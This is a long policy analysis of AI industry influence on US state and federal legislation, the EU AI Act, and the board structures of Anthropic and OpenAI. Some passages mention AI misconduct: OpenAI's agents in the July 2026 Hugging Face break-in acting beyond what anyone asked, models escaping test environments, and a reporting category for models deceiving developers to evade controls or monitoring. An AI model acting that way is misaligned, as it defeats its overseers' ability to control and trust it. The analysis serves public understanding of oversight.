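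The advocacy group Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 state AI bills signed into law out of more than 1,000. It quotes Dean Ball, who worked on AI in President Trump's science office, as saying that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation. If so, most of the bills would hardly matter to a frontier developer, and the overall passage rate reveals little about the few that would. California and Illinois had the most active bills but ranked only 12th and 34th in bills signed. Overloaded legislatures would produce that pattern, but so might lobbying in California, where most frontier developers are based.

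A bill can stall without a vote against it, as North Carolina's House Bill 934 did. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, two committees reported favorably on the bill within eight days in the spring of 2025, but it then went to the Election Law committee and stayed there. People interviewed for the study disagreed about the industry's role. One described companies as "begging for guardrails", while another warned that the large model providers had "enormous influence" and interests of their own.

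Three of the researchers, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, had earlier followed 150 AI bills in Congress from 2017 to August 2025. They found that 89 stalled in committee and three passed, none of them on AI safety. They report that 4.23% of AI bills were passed or declined, compared with 6.25% of all bills. On 150 bills that is a difference of about three, which could easily be chance. Their own tally of three passed and one declined would give 2.7% rather than 4.23%.

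Khan and colleagues recommended dedicated AI committees to stop bills from being buried, but their later finding about the states suggests that a specialist committee can make it easy to bury bills. Senators considering a new AI committee would have to decide whether it could hold bills indefinitely.

State AI committees that only study the subject exert influence mainly by holding meetings and publishing reports. *Regulating AI* (2026) cites research showing that states with these committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws, though states that already wanted such laws may have been the ones that set up committees.

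### The hearings that House Democrats wanted

Nineteen House Democrats signed Greg Casar's letter of August 10, 2026 to Speaker Johnson about the summer's break-ins. The letter asked for open hearings with testimony from independent experts as well as the executives (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). The signers included Ro Khanna, whose family trust held Nvidia shares, and Valerie Foushee, whose campaign had support from a Public First committee. Both asked for the hearings despite these ties, though members of the minority risk little by signing such a letter.

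The House Homeland Security Committee asked Altman for a briefing a week before Casar's letter. According to The Next Web, that was the only formal request backed by a committee as of August 10. Hawley's Senate subcommittee examined the break-ins in September, without Altman.

Late that month Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang and the heads of Google and Meta signed an accord on AI with President Trump. AP describes it as voluntary and focused on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. On December 1 a House Science subcommittee held a hearing titled "How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery" (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026).

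In the same week, Congress questioned Huang in private and then in public about how Nvidia's chips may have reached China. Republicans controlled both chambers, so Republican chairs were evidently willing to question a chief executive when the subject was China. Hawley's hearing also shows that a Republican chair could investigate the break-ins. Party loyalty therefore can't fully explain what the House didn't do, and individual chairs must have had some choice.

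Their reasons remain unclear. House chairs may have agreed with Johnson that light rules were best, wanted to avoid embarrassing the president, or listened to the companies. Evidence of capture would be something like a chair dropping a planned hearing after a developer called, and nobody has produced such a case.

Casar repeated his demand after Democrats won the midterms. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts senator, warned technology executives that they would have to plant new forests to supply the paper for all the subpoenas, according to Boursorama's *Midterms 2026*. Other Democrats have been more specific:

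- House committee leaders asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*
- Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports.
- Jim Himes of Connecticut said the House Intelligence Committee would pursue the questions about Nvidia's chips next year.
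- Delia Ramirez of Illinois, who wants to chair a Homeland Security subcommittee, led a letter to 12 technology companies about their work for that department.

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects such promises. Its entries from late November are mostly about Nvidia's chips, surveillance contractors and a complaint that Google was pressing schools to use AI. Committees have limited hearing days, so these subjects could displace safety testing at frontier developers even if no company lobbied against it. The 48-hour request has no legal force unless a committee follows it with a subpoena or Congress passes a law.

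Companies are preparing for the new committee chairs. Meta has hired former Democratic aides to represent it in Congress, Boursorama reports, citing Axios. The Democrats' treatment of Anthropic will help show whether donations influence oversight, because the company gave money to California Democrats just before the election. If Democratic chairs questioned Altman under oath but not Amodei, opposition to Trump wouldn't explain the difference, though OpenAI's more serious incident might explain some of it.

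### Letting the whole chamber choose the chair

In the US Congress, each party decides which of its members will lead committees. In the British House of Commons, all members of Parliament (MPs) elect most chairs of select committees, which question ministers, officials and companies. Under this system, introduced in 2010, the parties first divide the chairs roughly in proportion to their seats in the House, and MPs then vote by secret ballot. Party managers, known as whips, used to control most of the seats on these committees. In 2001, Labour's whips tried to drop two chairs who had been awkward for the government, but MPs voted to keep them.

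When the whole chamber elects committee chairs, a governing party's candidate therefore benefits from opposition votes. For example, a governing party with 400 of a chamber's 600 MPs might prefer a loyal candidate to an independent-minded one by 220 to 180. If the 200 opposition MPs prefer the independent-minded candidate by 170 to 30, that candidate wins by 350 to 250. Under this system, a Republican House might have had more chairs like Hawley in 2026, because Democrats would have helped to choose them.

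British committee chairs sometimes press their own party's government. In August 2023 the Commons science committee, chaired by the Conservative Greg Clark, urged the Conservative government to bring in a focused AI bill, but the government didn't do so. Select committees can't force a government to legislate, and they have trouble compelling witnesses too. Mark Zuckerberg refused repeated requests to appear before the Commons culture committee in 2018, although he had testified in Washington that spring.

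Electing chairs this way weakens party leaders' control but does much less to limit industry influence. If most MPs share an industry's assumptions, they may elect a chair who shares them too. The British system does offer some protection against capture, partly because its chairs have less power. A select committee can't block a bill, so a developer has less reason to court its chair than to court a US committee chair.

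### What 17 experts described

Wei, Ezell and colleagues did 17 interviews with experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking how companies influence US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before most of today's AI laws and election spending existed. One was with a current congressional staffer and one with a former staffer. The rest were with researchers, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The interviewer showed people a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

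| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, such as withholding details of models | 9 |
| Status as technical experts or admired executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Setting the agenda means influencing which questions policymakers ask. Interviewees said companies warned of an arms race with China and presented safety as being in conflict with innovation. The former congressional staffer said companies liked to argue over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can always add to.

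Some of what interviewees described could be either influence or useful expertise. Companies had helped pay for technically trained staff in Congress, and the former staffer thought such expertise sometimes made offices less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. The staff may have been protecting their funders, or they may have recognized rules that wouldn't work. Counting how many interviewees mentioned a channel doesn't show which explanation is right.

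Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about the level of industry influence. Most of those worries were about rules that were too weak or missing, and only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. Interviewees also disagreed about what regulation was for. Fifteen mentioned preventing harm, but no other goal came up in more than seven interviews. People with different views of the public interest will also disagree about when policy has moved away from it.

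Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their sample wasn't random. They chose people partly through searches and referrals, and didn't contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the interviews lack a current insider's view. Showing interviewees a list probably prompted them to mention channels they wouldn't have thought of otherwise. The low count for donations is almost certainly out of date. One interviewee expected donations to matter more later, and the two AI super PAC networks have since spent tens of millions of dollars.

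### 27 tactics in 100 news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials, sponsoring research and exaggerating what a technology can do. Two people independently read each of 100 news articles and recorded which mechanisms it described.

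They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate, and breaking existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments that they regard as justifying capture. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it creates red tape (15).

Birhane and colleagues drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that researchers had shared on a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from periods around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The results differed sharply between the two groups.

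| | Articles shared by researchers (25) | Reuters articles (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles describing lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles describing moves between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |

The researchers had been collecting articles about regulation and capture, so lobbying unsurprisingly appeared more often in them. Lobbying appeared in 12% of all 100 articles, but that figure depends on the mix of sources and can't show how common lobbying is. Even the Reuters sample isn't typical of AI news, because the search was for articles on AI policy in periods when governments and companies were meeting about it.

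The two coders also found the mechanisms hard to apply consistently. On the first reading, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, overlapped on 44 and had nothing in common on 35. Exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 options, but no overlap on a third of the articles is a lot. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. In one case, a coder had labeled a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defense company as economic coercion of government. The two dropped the label after deciding that it should cover only explicit threats.

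Some of the mechanisms wouldn't count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company that breaks a privacy law, for example, hasn't necessarily changed how anyone oversees it. Birhane and colleagues say their results can't show whether any of the tactics affected regulation. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy outcome that harms the public. This requirement helps explain why they warn against declaring US policy captured, while Birhane and colleagues see capture in 89 of 100 articles.

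The study also has no comparison group, because Birhane and colleagues didn't apply their list to coverage of another industry or to groups that want stricter AI rules. A labor union that lobbied for limits on AI in the workplace, gave money to candidates and ran advertisements against a bill would use at least three of the same tactics.

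## Histories of AI bills in the United States and Europe

Successive drafts of a bill are public, so anyone can see which clauses legislators removed. This makes it much easier to check whether policy moved toward the industry, which is the second step of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Checking the third step, whether the industry caused the movement, depends on knowing what companies and officials told each other in private.

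### SB 1047 and the members from Silicon Valley

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have needed a way to turn those models off.

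Wiener softened the bill over the summer. Anthropic, which had asked for some of the changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it, as did a coalition of business and free-market groups. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the coalition accepted that Wiener's side had made several amendments in good faith but objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

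Eight California Democrats in the US House asked Newsom to veto the bill on August 15, 2024, before the state legislature had finished voting. GovTech called the move unusual. Three of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, represented Silicon Valley. According to Roll Call (2024), the eight argued that the makers of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, can't be expected to control what users do with them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also opposed the bill but said it favored AI regulation in general.

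In a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren further argued that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and that Congress should write them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice (now Encode AI), a youth group that cosponsored the bill, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it was surprising to see members "mired in gridlock on federal AI regulation" try to obstruct a state. Congress has still not passed a broad AI law, so Gandhi's complaint still applies.

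Local interest could explain the position of the three members from Silicon Valley, but it explains the other five members' position less well. Lofgren and Eshoo had helped write a federal AI law in 2020, so their belief that Congress should handle the subject predated this fight. They may have meant what they wrote, despite Lofgren's donations from the internet industry.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive, large-scale models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Business groups had made a similar criticism.

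Most of the industry clearly got the policy it wanted and had worked for. Showing that this work caused the veto would require knowing what Newsom's office thought before the companies contacted it, though his next decision is a clue.

### SB 53 and the missing correspondence

In September 2025, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Like SB 1047, it places its main duties only on developers of the largest models, in this case those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This suggests that the narrow focus on large models was not the decisive problem with SB 1047. SB 53 leaves out the earlier bill's liability for harm and its requirement that developers be able to turn a model off.

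A charitable explanation is that a rule that only requires disclosure does less damage if it covers the wrong companies, so the same flaw might justify rejecting a strict bill but not a mild one. Even so, Newsom's stated objection to the first bill was plainly not his only reason for rejecting it.

SB 53 itself got weaker in its last weeks. According to the San Francisco Public Press (2026), a local newsroom whose account is sharply critical of the companies, late amendments did four things:

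- cut the fines
- narrowed the protection for whistleblowers
- removed audits by outside firms
- relaxed the rules on reporting, so that a company whose model weights are stolen has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury.

Model weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and someone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. A report made after such a theft has led to a death is of little use as a warning.

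The removal of the audits is the easiest cut to judge because it can be compared with expert advice. After the earlier veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who concluded that independent risk assessment was essential "to align commercial incentives with public welfare", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The final law went against their advice, in the direction most companies preferred.

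It is unclear who asked for this change. The Public Press requested Wiener's correspondence with the industry from the period when the bill was changing. Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release the documents because California's open-records law for the legislature exempts lawmakers' correspondence. This is a clear case of the test failing because records are unavailable, though they may well exist.

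Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and it spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill. The filings don't show what it asked for. Before endorsing the bill, it might have argued for keeping the audits or for dropping them.

Even without pressure from lobbyists, Wiener had a reason to give way. Newsom had vetoed his last attempt, and a weak law may be better than a second veto. That leaves the question of whether lobbying influenced Newsom, whose private reasons are no easier to find than Wiener's.

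### New York's RAISE Act

New York's bill went through the same process a few months later and is better documented. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025. Bores wanted developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks.

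Two of the four provisions, the whistleblower clause and the audits, were removed before the legislature voted. Open States, which tracks state legislation, lists amendments on June 3 and June 9 and passage on June 12. Bores said New York's labor law already covered most or all of the conduct that the whistleblower clause addressed. MultiState does not explain why the audits were removed.

New York's governor can leave a bill unsigned for months and then negotiate changes to it in private. In this procedure, called a chapter amendment, the governor signs the original bill and the legislature later passes a second one with the agreed changes. Governor Kathy Hochul had until December 19 to decide on the AI bill. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she proposed that month to replace the whole text with a near copy of SB 53. Legislators saw this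 as a take-it-or-leave-it offer and thought she would probably veto the bill if they refused, according to City & State New York (2025).

Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, with a deal to rewrite it, and signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026. The table compares the bill that passed with the current law. Hochul's first offer was a near copy of SB 53, so the middle column also roughly shows what she proposed.

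| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| What developers must report | Incidents that show an increased risk of critical harm, including theft of model weights | Mostly incidents that have already caused harm | Mostly incidents that have already caused harm |
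| Deadline for a report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | Not covered | Not covered |
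| Who receives the reports | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The law as first signed would have taken effect after 90 days, on March 19, 2026. The rewrite moved the date to January 1, 2027. Large developers have to register with the state by then, through a portal that opened in November.

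Two changes to the text have received less attention. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) let the attorney general fine a developer and ask a court to order it to stop breaking the law. The amended version on the Senate's website allows only fines, and only against large developers. A startup that has raised billions and trained a frontier model, but earns little, still has to report incidents, though the attorney general can't fine it for failing to.

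Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must now report require harm to have happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 illustrates how these rules differ from the original list of reportable behavior. OpenAI's agents did things that nobody had asked them to do, which the original list covered if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, an incident in which nobody died or was hurt would count only if it caused more than $1 billion in damage, or if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that met the rest of the definition. A company's lawyers could dispute the deception for far longer than the 72 hours allowed for reporting.

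Some changes made the law stricter. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50. Large developers must now send the state summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must fund the new office, which can write further rules.

### What the governor and the sponsors said

Hochul explained in the memo accompanying her signature that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This is a fair criticism of the ban on unsafe releases, because the bill never defined an "unreasonable risk" and a developer could have faced a $10 million fine for judging it differently from the attorney general.

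A desire for clearer law doesn't explain most of the entries in the table. Theft of model weights is about as specific as a legal trigger can be, and cutting a fine by 90% doesn't make a law clearer.

The wish for states to have matching rules explains more. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the deal, saying that aligning New York with California would reduce a patchwork of laws. A company that operates in both states does save money if the definitions match, but the fines could differ without adding any paperwork.

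The sponsors defended the result by comparing it with the alternatives, Hochul's copy of SB 53 or a veto. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists what they recovered: the 72-hour deadline, a duty to report when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, safety plans written "in detail", and the new office. Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country. Bores said they had shown that SB 53 was a first step, not the ceiling that some in the industry claimed. Both claims were reasonable at the time if one compares the law with California's and leaves out the bill that New York's legislature had passed in June.

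Gounardes was franker a few weeks later, when he told the Public Press that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view". He also said he had felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists during the talks.

### Money from both directions

Critics think industry money bought Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act. David Dayen points out in The American Prospect that Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul. A group aligned with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz was texting New Yorkers against the bill, and the super PAC network Leading the Future released its first advertisement attacking Bores in the same week as Hochul's rewrite. The journalist Issie Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quotes a source who had seen the rewrite: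 "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her."

The bill's supporters raised money for Hochul too. Bores cohosted an event in October that brought in about $250,000. Some of Dayen's sources suspect that Hochul waited so long to act on the bill to collect donations from both sides. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations have no effect on government decisions.

If both sides paid, the payments can't easily explain why one of them got more. The industry side may have given more, or Hochul may have worried about what Leading the Future would do next, or may have agreed with the industry from the start. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, so Hochul's first offer went further than the local lobby had asked, which the capture theory doesn't easily explain.

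New York has a benchmark for the public interest, since majorities in both chambers had voted for the June bill. The Public Press also found that 73 of the 79 letters to legislators supported it, though letters mostly come from people organized enough to write them. Almost every line that changed moved policy away from that benchmark and toward the industry, a shift the industry openly sought. But the case does not meet the test's requirement to show cause, because the important negotiations took place in private between the governor's office and legislative leaders, and what the public knows about them comes from anonymous sources and from Gounardes.

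Capture requires a lasting shift, and it is also too early to say that this one will last. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Hochul said the state might require a "kill switch", an emergency shutdown for advanced models much like the duty in the bill that Newsom vetoed. Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring independent audits from the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), so if the companies had hoped that SB 53 would set the upper limit on state requirements, they were wrong within a year.

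Legislators will find it hard to judge how the New York law is working. The public-records law doesn't apply to incident reports, and legislative leaders and the heads of the two technology committees will get only an annual summary with the names removed. The first summary is due in January 2028.

### Lobbyists for stricter laws

Safety groups work on state bills much as companies do. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), written from a conservative point of view, describes the work of Encode AI and the Secure AI Project in three Republican states. In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same law firm within days of each other and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying between January and mid-March. In mid-January, a Republican introduced a bill they supported.

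In January 2026, Encode AI gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah. Days later Fiefia introduced HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Many people would call it capture if a developer gave $10,000 to a legislator who then introduced a bill the developer favored.

As with the congressional aides' trip to Austin, the timing is weak evidence, and Encode AI may have chosen Fiefia because he was already writing the bill. These groups also don't fit the definition of capture, since the law would not oversee them. But the Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, so it is difficult to check whose interests it serves.

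Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that an AI bill in Utah cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate. On February 12, the White House had written to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The letter is a rare document that plausibly explains why a bill died, but it doesn't show whether any company had asked the White House to write it.

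### The ten-year bar and what came after

The industry's largest defeat came in Congress. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their main budget bill. Trade groups and several large technology companies wanted to keep states from regulating AI, though Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed the moratorium. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The margin of the vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed it, voted to strike it after a compromise collapsed, and senators have little reason to stay on the losing side once the outcome is clear. Still, the industry lost completely despite having far more lobbyists in Washington than its opponents.

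The proposed ban on all state AI laws probably failed partly because it was so broad. It threatened rules on child safety, faked videos and the use of musicians' voices, which united governors, parents' groups and the music business against it. The cuts to SB 53 and the RAISE Act concerned details such as the definition of a reportable incident, which hardly anyone outside the field would notice. Concentrated interests do best when the question is technical and legislators don't have to vote on it separately.

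Since then, supporters of a national standard have asked for less and offered more. The table follows the main attempts.

| Attempt | Effect on state laws | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, 2025 | None allowed for ten years | Nothing |
| President Trump's executive order, December 2025 | The Justice Department challenges them in court, and states with "onerous" ones lose some federal broadband money | Nothing |
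| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | No state rules on how companies build models, for three years | Outside safety audits twice a year, for large developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review |
| Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Stricter state laws survive, weaker ones give way | Federal requirements become a minimum |

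Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the 2026 draft. It can be read as a trade in which companies would accept audits in return for relief from state laws. Shaw describes its three-year bar as covering new state rules, but it would also have covered existing ones. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office named a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labeling AI content, and said that the state frontier safety laws would be "federalized".

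Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told the same event that large developers as well as safety advocates supported outside audits. If so, the audits may have been a smaller concession than they look. Others objected to accepting a freeze in exchange. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, and Fiefia said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

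Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee. The parts on research cleared the House Science Committee in July. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, went to Energy and Commerce, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. After Democrats won the House, Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a proposal that would let stricter state laws stand, on November 19, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before January 3, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

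Under the test for capture, the moratorium was a clear but failed attempt at capture. The federal draft is harder to classify, because its audits go beyond anything in California or New York, but the industry had wanted its bar on state laws for years. The draft was released just after the industry-funded trip to Austin, but the published drafts don't show who proposed which clause. Trahan's change after the election is better documented, and it went against the industry. The coming Democratic majority explains it well enough.

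### The European Union without super PACs

American accounts of capture usually attribute it to campaign money. French law bans companies from giving money to parties or candidates, yet France came close to removing the EU AI Act's rules for the most powerful models.

The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to put binding duties on the makers of foundation models, large models that other products are built on. In November, with negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing that these developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. They argued that the AI Act should regulate uses of AI, not the technology. American business groups later made a similar argument against SB 1047.

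France and Germany each had a national champion, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, and he spoke publicly against strict rules. Mistral therefore had access to the government without making donations. But a French government might have defended a promising French company without being encouraged to, as a member of Congress defends a local employer.

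The three governments got part of what they wanted. Under the deal of December 2023, all makers of general-purpose models have to document them, and those whose models required the most computing power must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. These duties are binding, and the Commission can impose fines. In February 2024, before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included an investment. Some members were angry because they had heard for months that lighter rules would help Europe compete with American giants.

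Industry tried again in July 2025, when more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the duties for general-purpose models and the separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. The Commission let the duties on models begin on schedule that August. In November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, saying the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready.

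The stated reason for the delay was true, since the standards were late. The delay was also half of what the companies had asked for, and they didn't get the other half. The few developers of powerful models got no delay, while a large and scattered group of banks, manufacturers and employers did, which is the reverse of what Stigler's theory would suggest. Many firms in that group are important employers in nearly every member state, which may matter more to a European government than anything a frontier developer can offer.

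## What company charters and policies let boards do

Laws such as SB 53 place duties on a company, and its directors have to see that the company meets them. Their power to do this depends on company law, the company's charter and safety policies, any agreements with regulators, and the prospectus a company publishes before selling shares to the public.

### The duty to find out

Most frontier developers follow Delaware company law, which requires directors to try in good faith to have a system that brings them the information they need to monitor the company. The rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders blamed the directors for missing the payments. Later rulings narrowed directors' liability to cases where the board made no real effort to set up such a system, or had one and knowingly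 ignored what it showed.

Plaintiffs hardly ever won these cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell, a Texas company. Its factories had been failing hygiene tests for years, but no board committee dealt with food safety, the directors set aside no regular time for it, and managers had no instructions to tell them about bad results. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead. The court reasoned that managers' dealings with food inspectors were not enough, because the board itself had no way to hear about the company's most important risk. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar case against Boeing's directors over two crashes that killed 346 people. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

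A frontier developer whose directors had no regular way to learn about models escaping from test environments would look a lot like Blue Bell. But directors can easily satisfy their duty of oversight. A board that gets a bland safety summary every quarter has a reporting system, and a court will seldom ask whether the system is any good.

Delaware judges have also applied the duty mainly to illegal conduct and have been reluctant to punish directors for taking business risks. Until recently, a developer could run a reckless test without breaking any law written for AI. Under SB 53, a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own published safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. Even so, directors who ignore reports that their company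 is breaking its framework may now be ignoring illegal conduct.

Only shareholders can bring these cases. They sue on the company's behalf, any money recovered goes to the company, and they usually have to first persuade a judge that the board can't fairly decide whether to sue. Someone harmed by a model would have to sue under other laws.

### The duty to balance

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. A court will accept the balance they choose if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and reached a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve.

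Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have wide discretion. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost the owners $5 billion and saved everyone combined an expected $6 billion. A PBC's directors could lawfully delay the release or go ahead with it. The PBC form protects directors who put safety first from investors who object, but it does not require them to do so.

Delaware also limits who can sue over the balance. The plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million in shares. Anthropic's investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, so 2% was then worth about $19 billion. The company listed on November 19 at $83 a share, and a holder of about 24,100 shares now meets the test. Going public therefore made it much easier for investors with $2 million in shares to enforce Anthropic's mission in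 court. OpenAI is still private. Its nonprofit's stake, roughly a quarter of the company, is worth close to $200 billion, so 2% is worth about $16 billion.

A company can also stop being a benefit corporation. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing it, CNBC reported in 2025. Since 2020, Delaware has let a public benefit corporation become an ordinary corporation by a majority vote of its shares, unless its charter requires more.

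### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the two officials obtained 20 concessions in return. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt releases and reviews how the company develops models. Not For Private Gain thinks the most important concession is a rule that directors deciding on safety and security may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

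The mission-only rule is stricter than the usual balance. In deciding on the six-week delay, a director at Anthropic can weigh the shareholders' $5 billion loss against the danger, while a director at OpenAI cannot count that loss at all. But an OpenAI director could still bring in much of what the rule excludes by arguing that a delay would help a less careful rival, which is bad for humanity, or that the company needs the revenue to stay at the frontier and pursue its mission.

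What the rule covers also depends on what counts as a safety and security decision. Releasing a model surely counts, but restarting tests after a containment failure or choosing how much monitoring to pay for less clearly does, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. The problems in the summer of 2026 came from models under test, so a committee that only judged releases would have had nothing to decide until they were over. The contract and board resolution that define the SSC's powers are also not public.

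The nonprofit's control over the company is weaker than it looks because nearly all the same people sit on both boards. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC, is the only member of the nonprofit's board who is not also a company director. If the company's directors neglected safety, nearly all the people with the power to remove them would be those same directors. The agreements deal with this partly by requiring yearly training on the two sets of duties, which seems a mild remedy.

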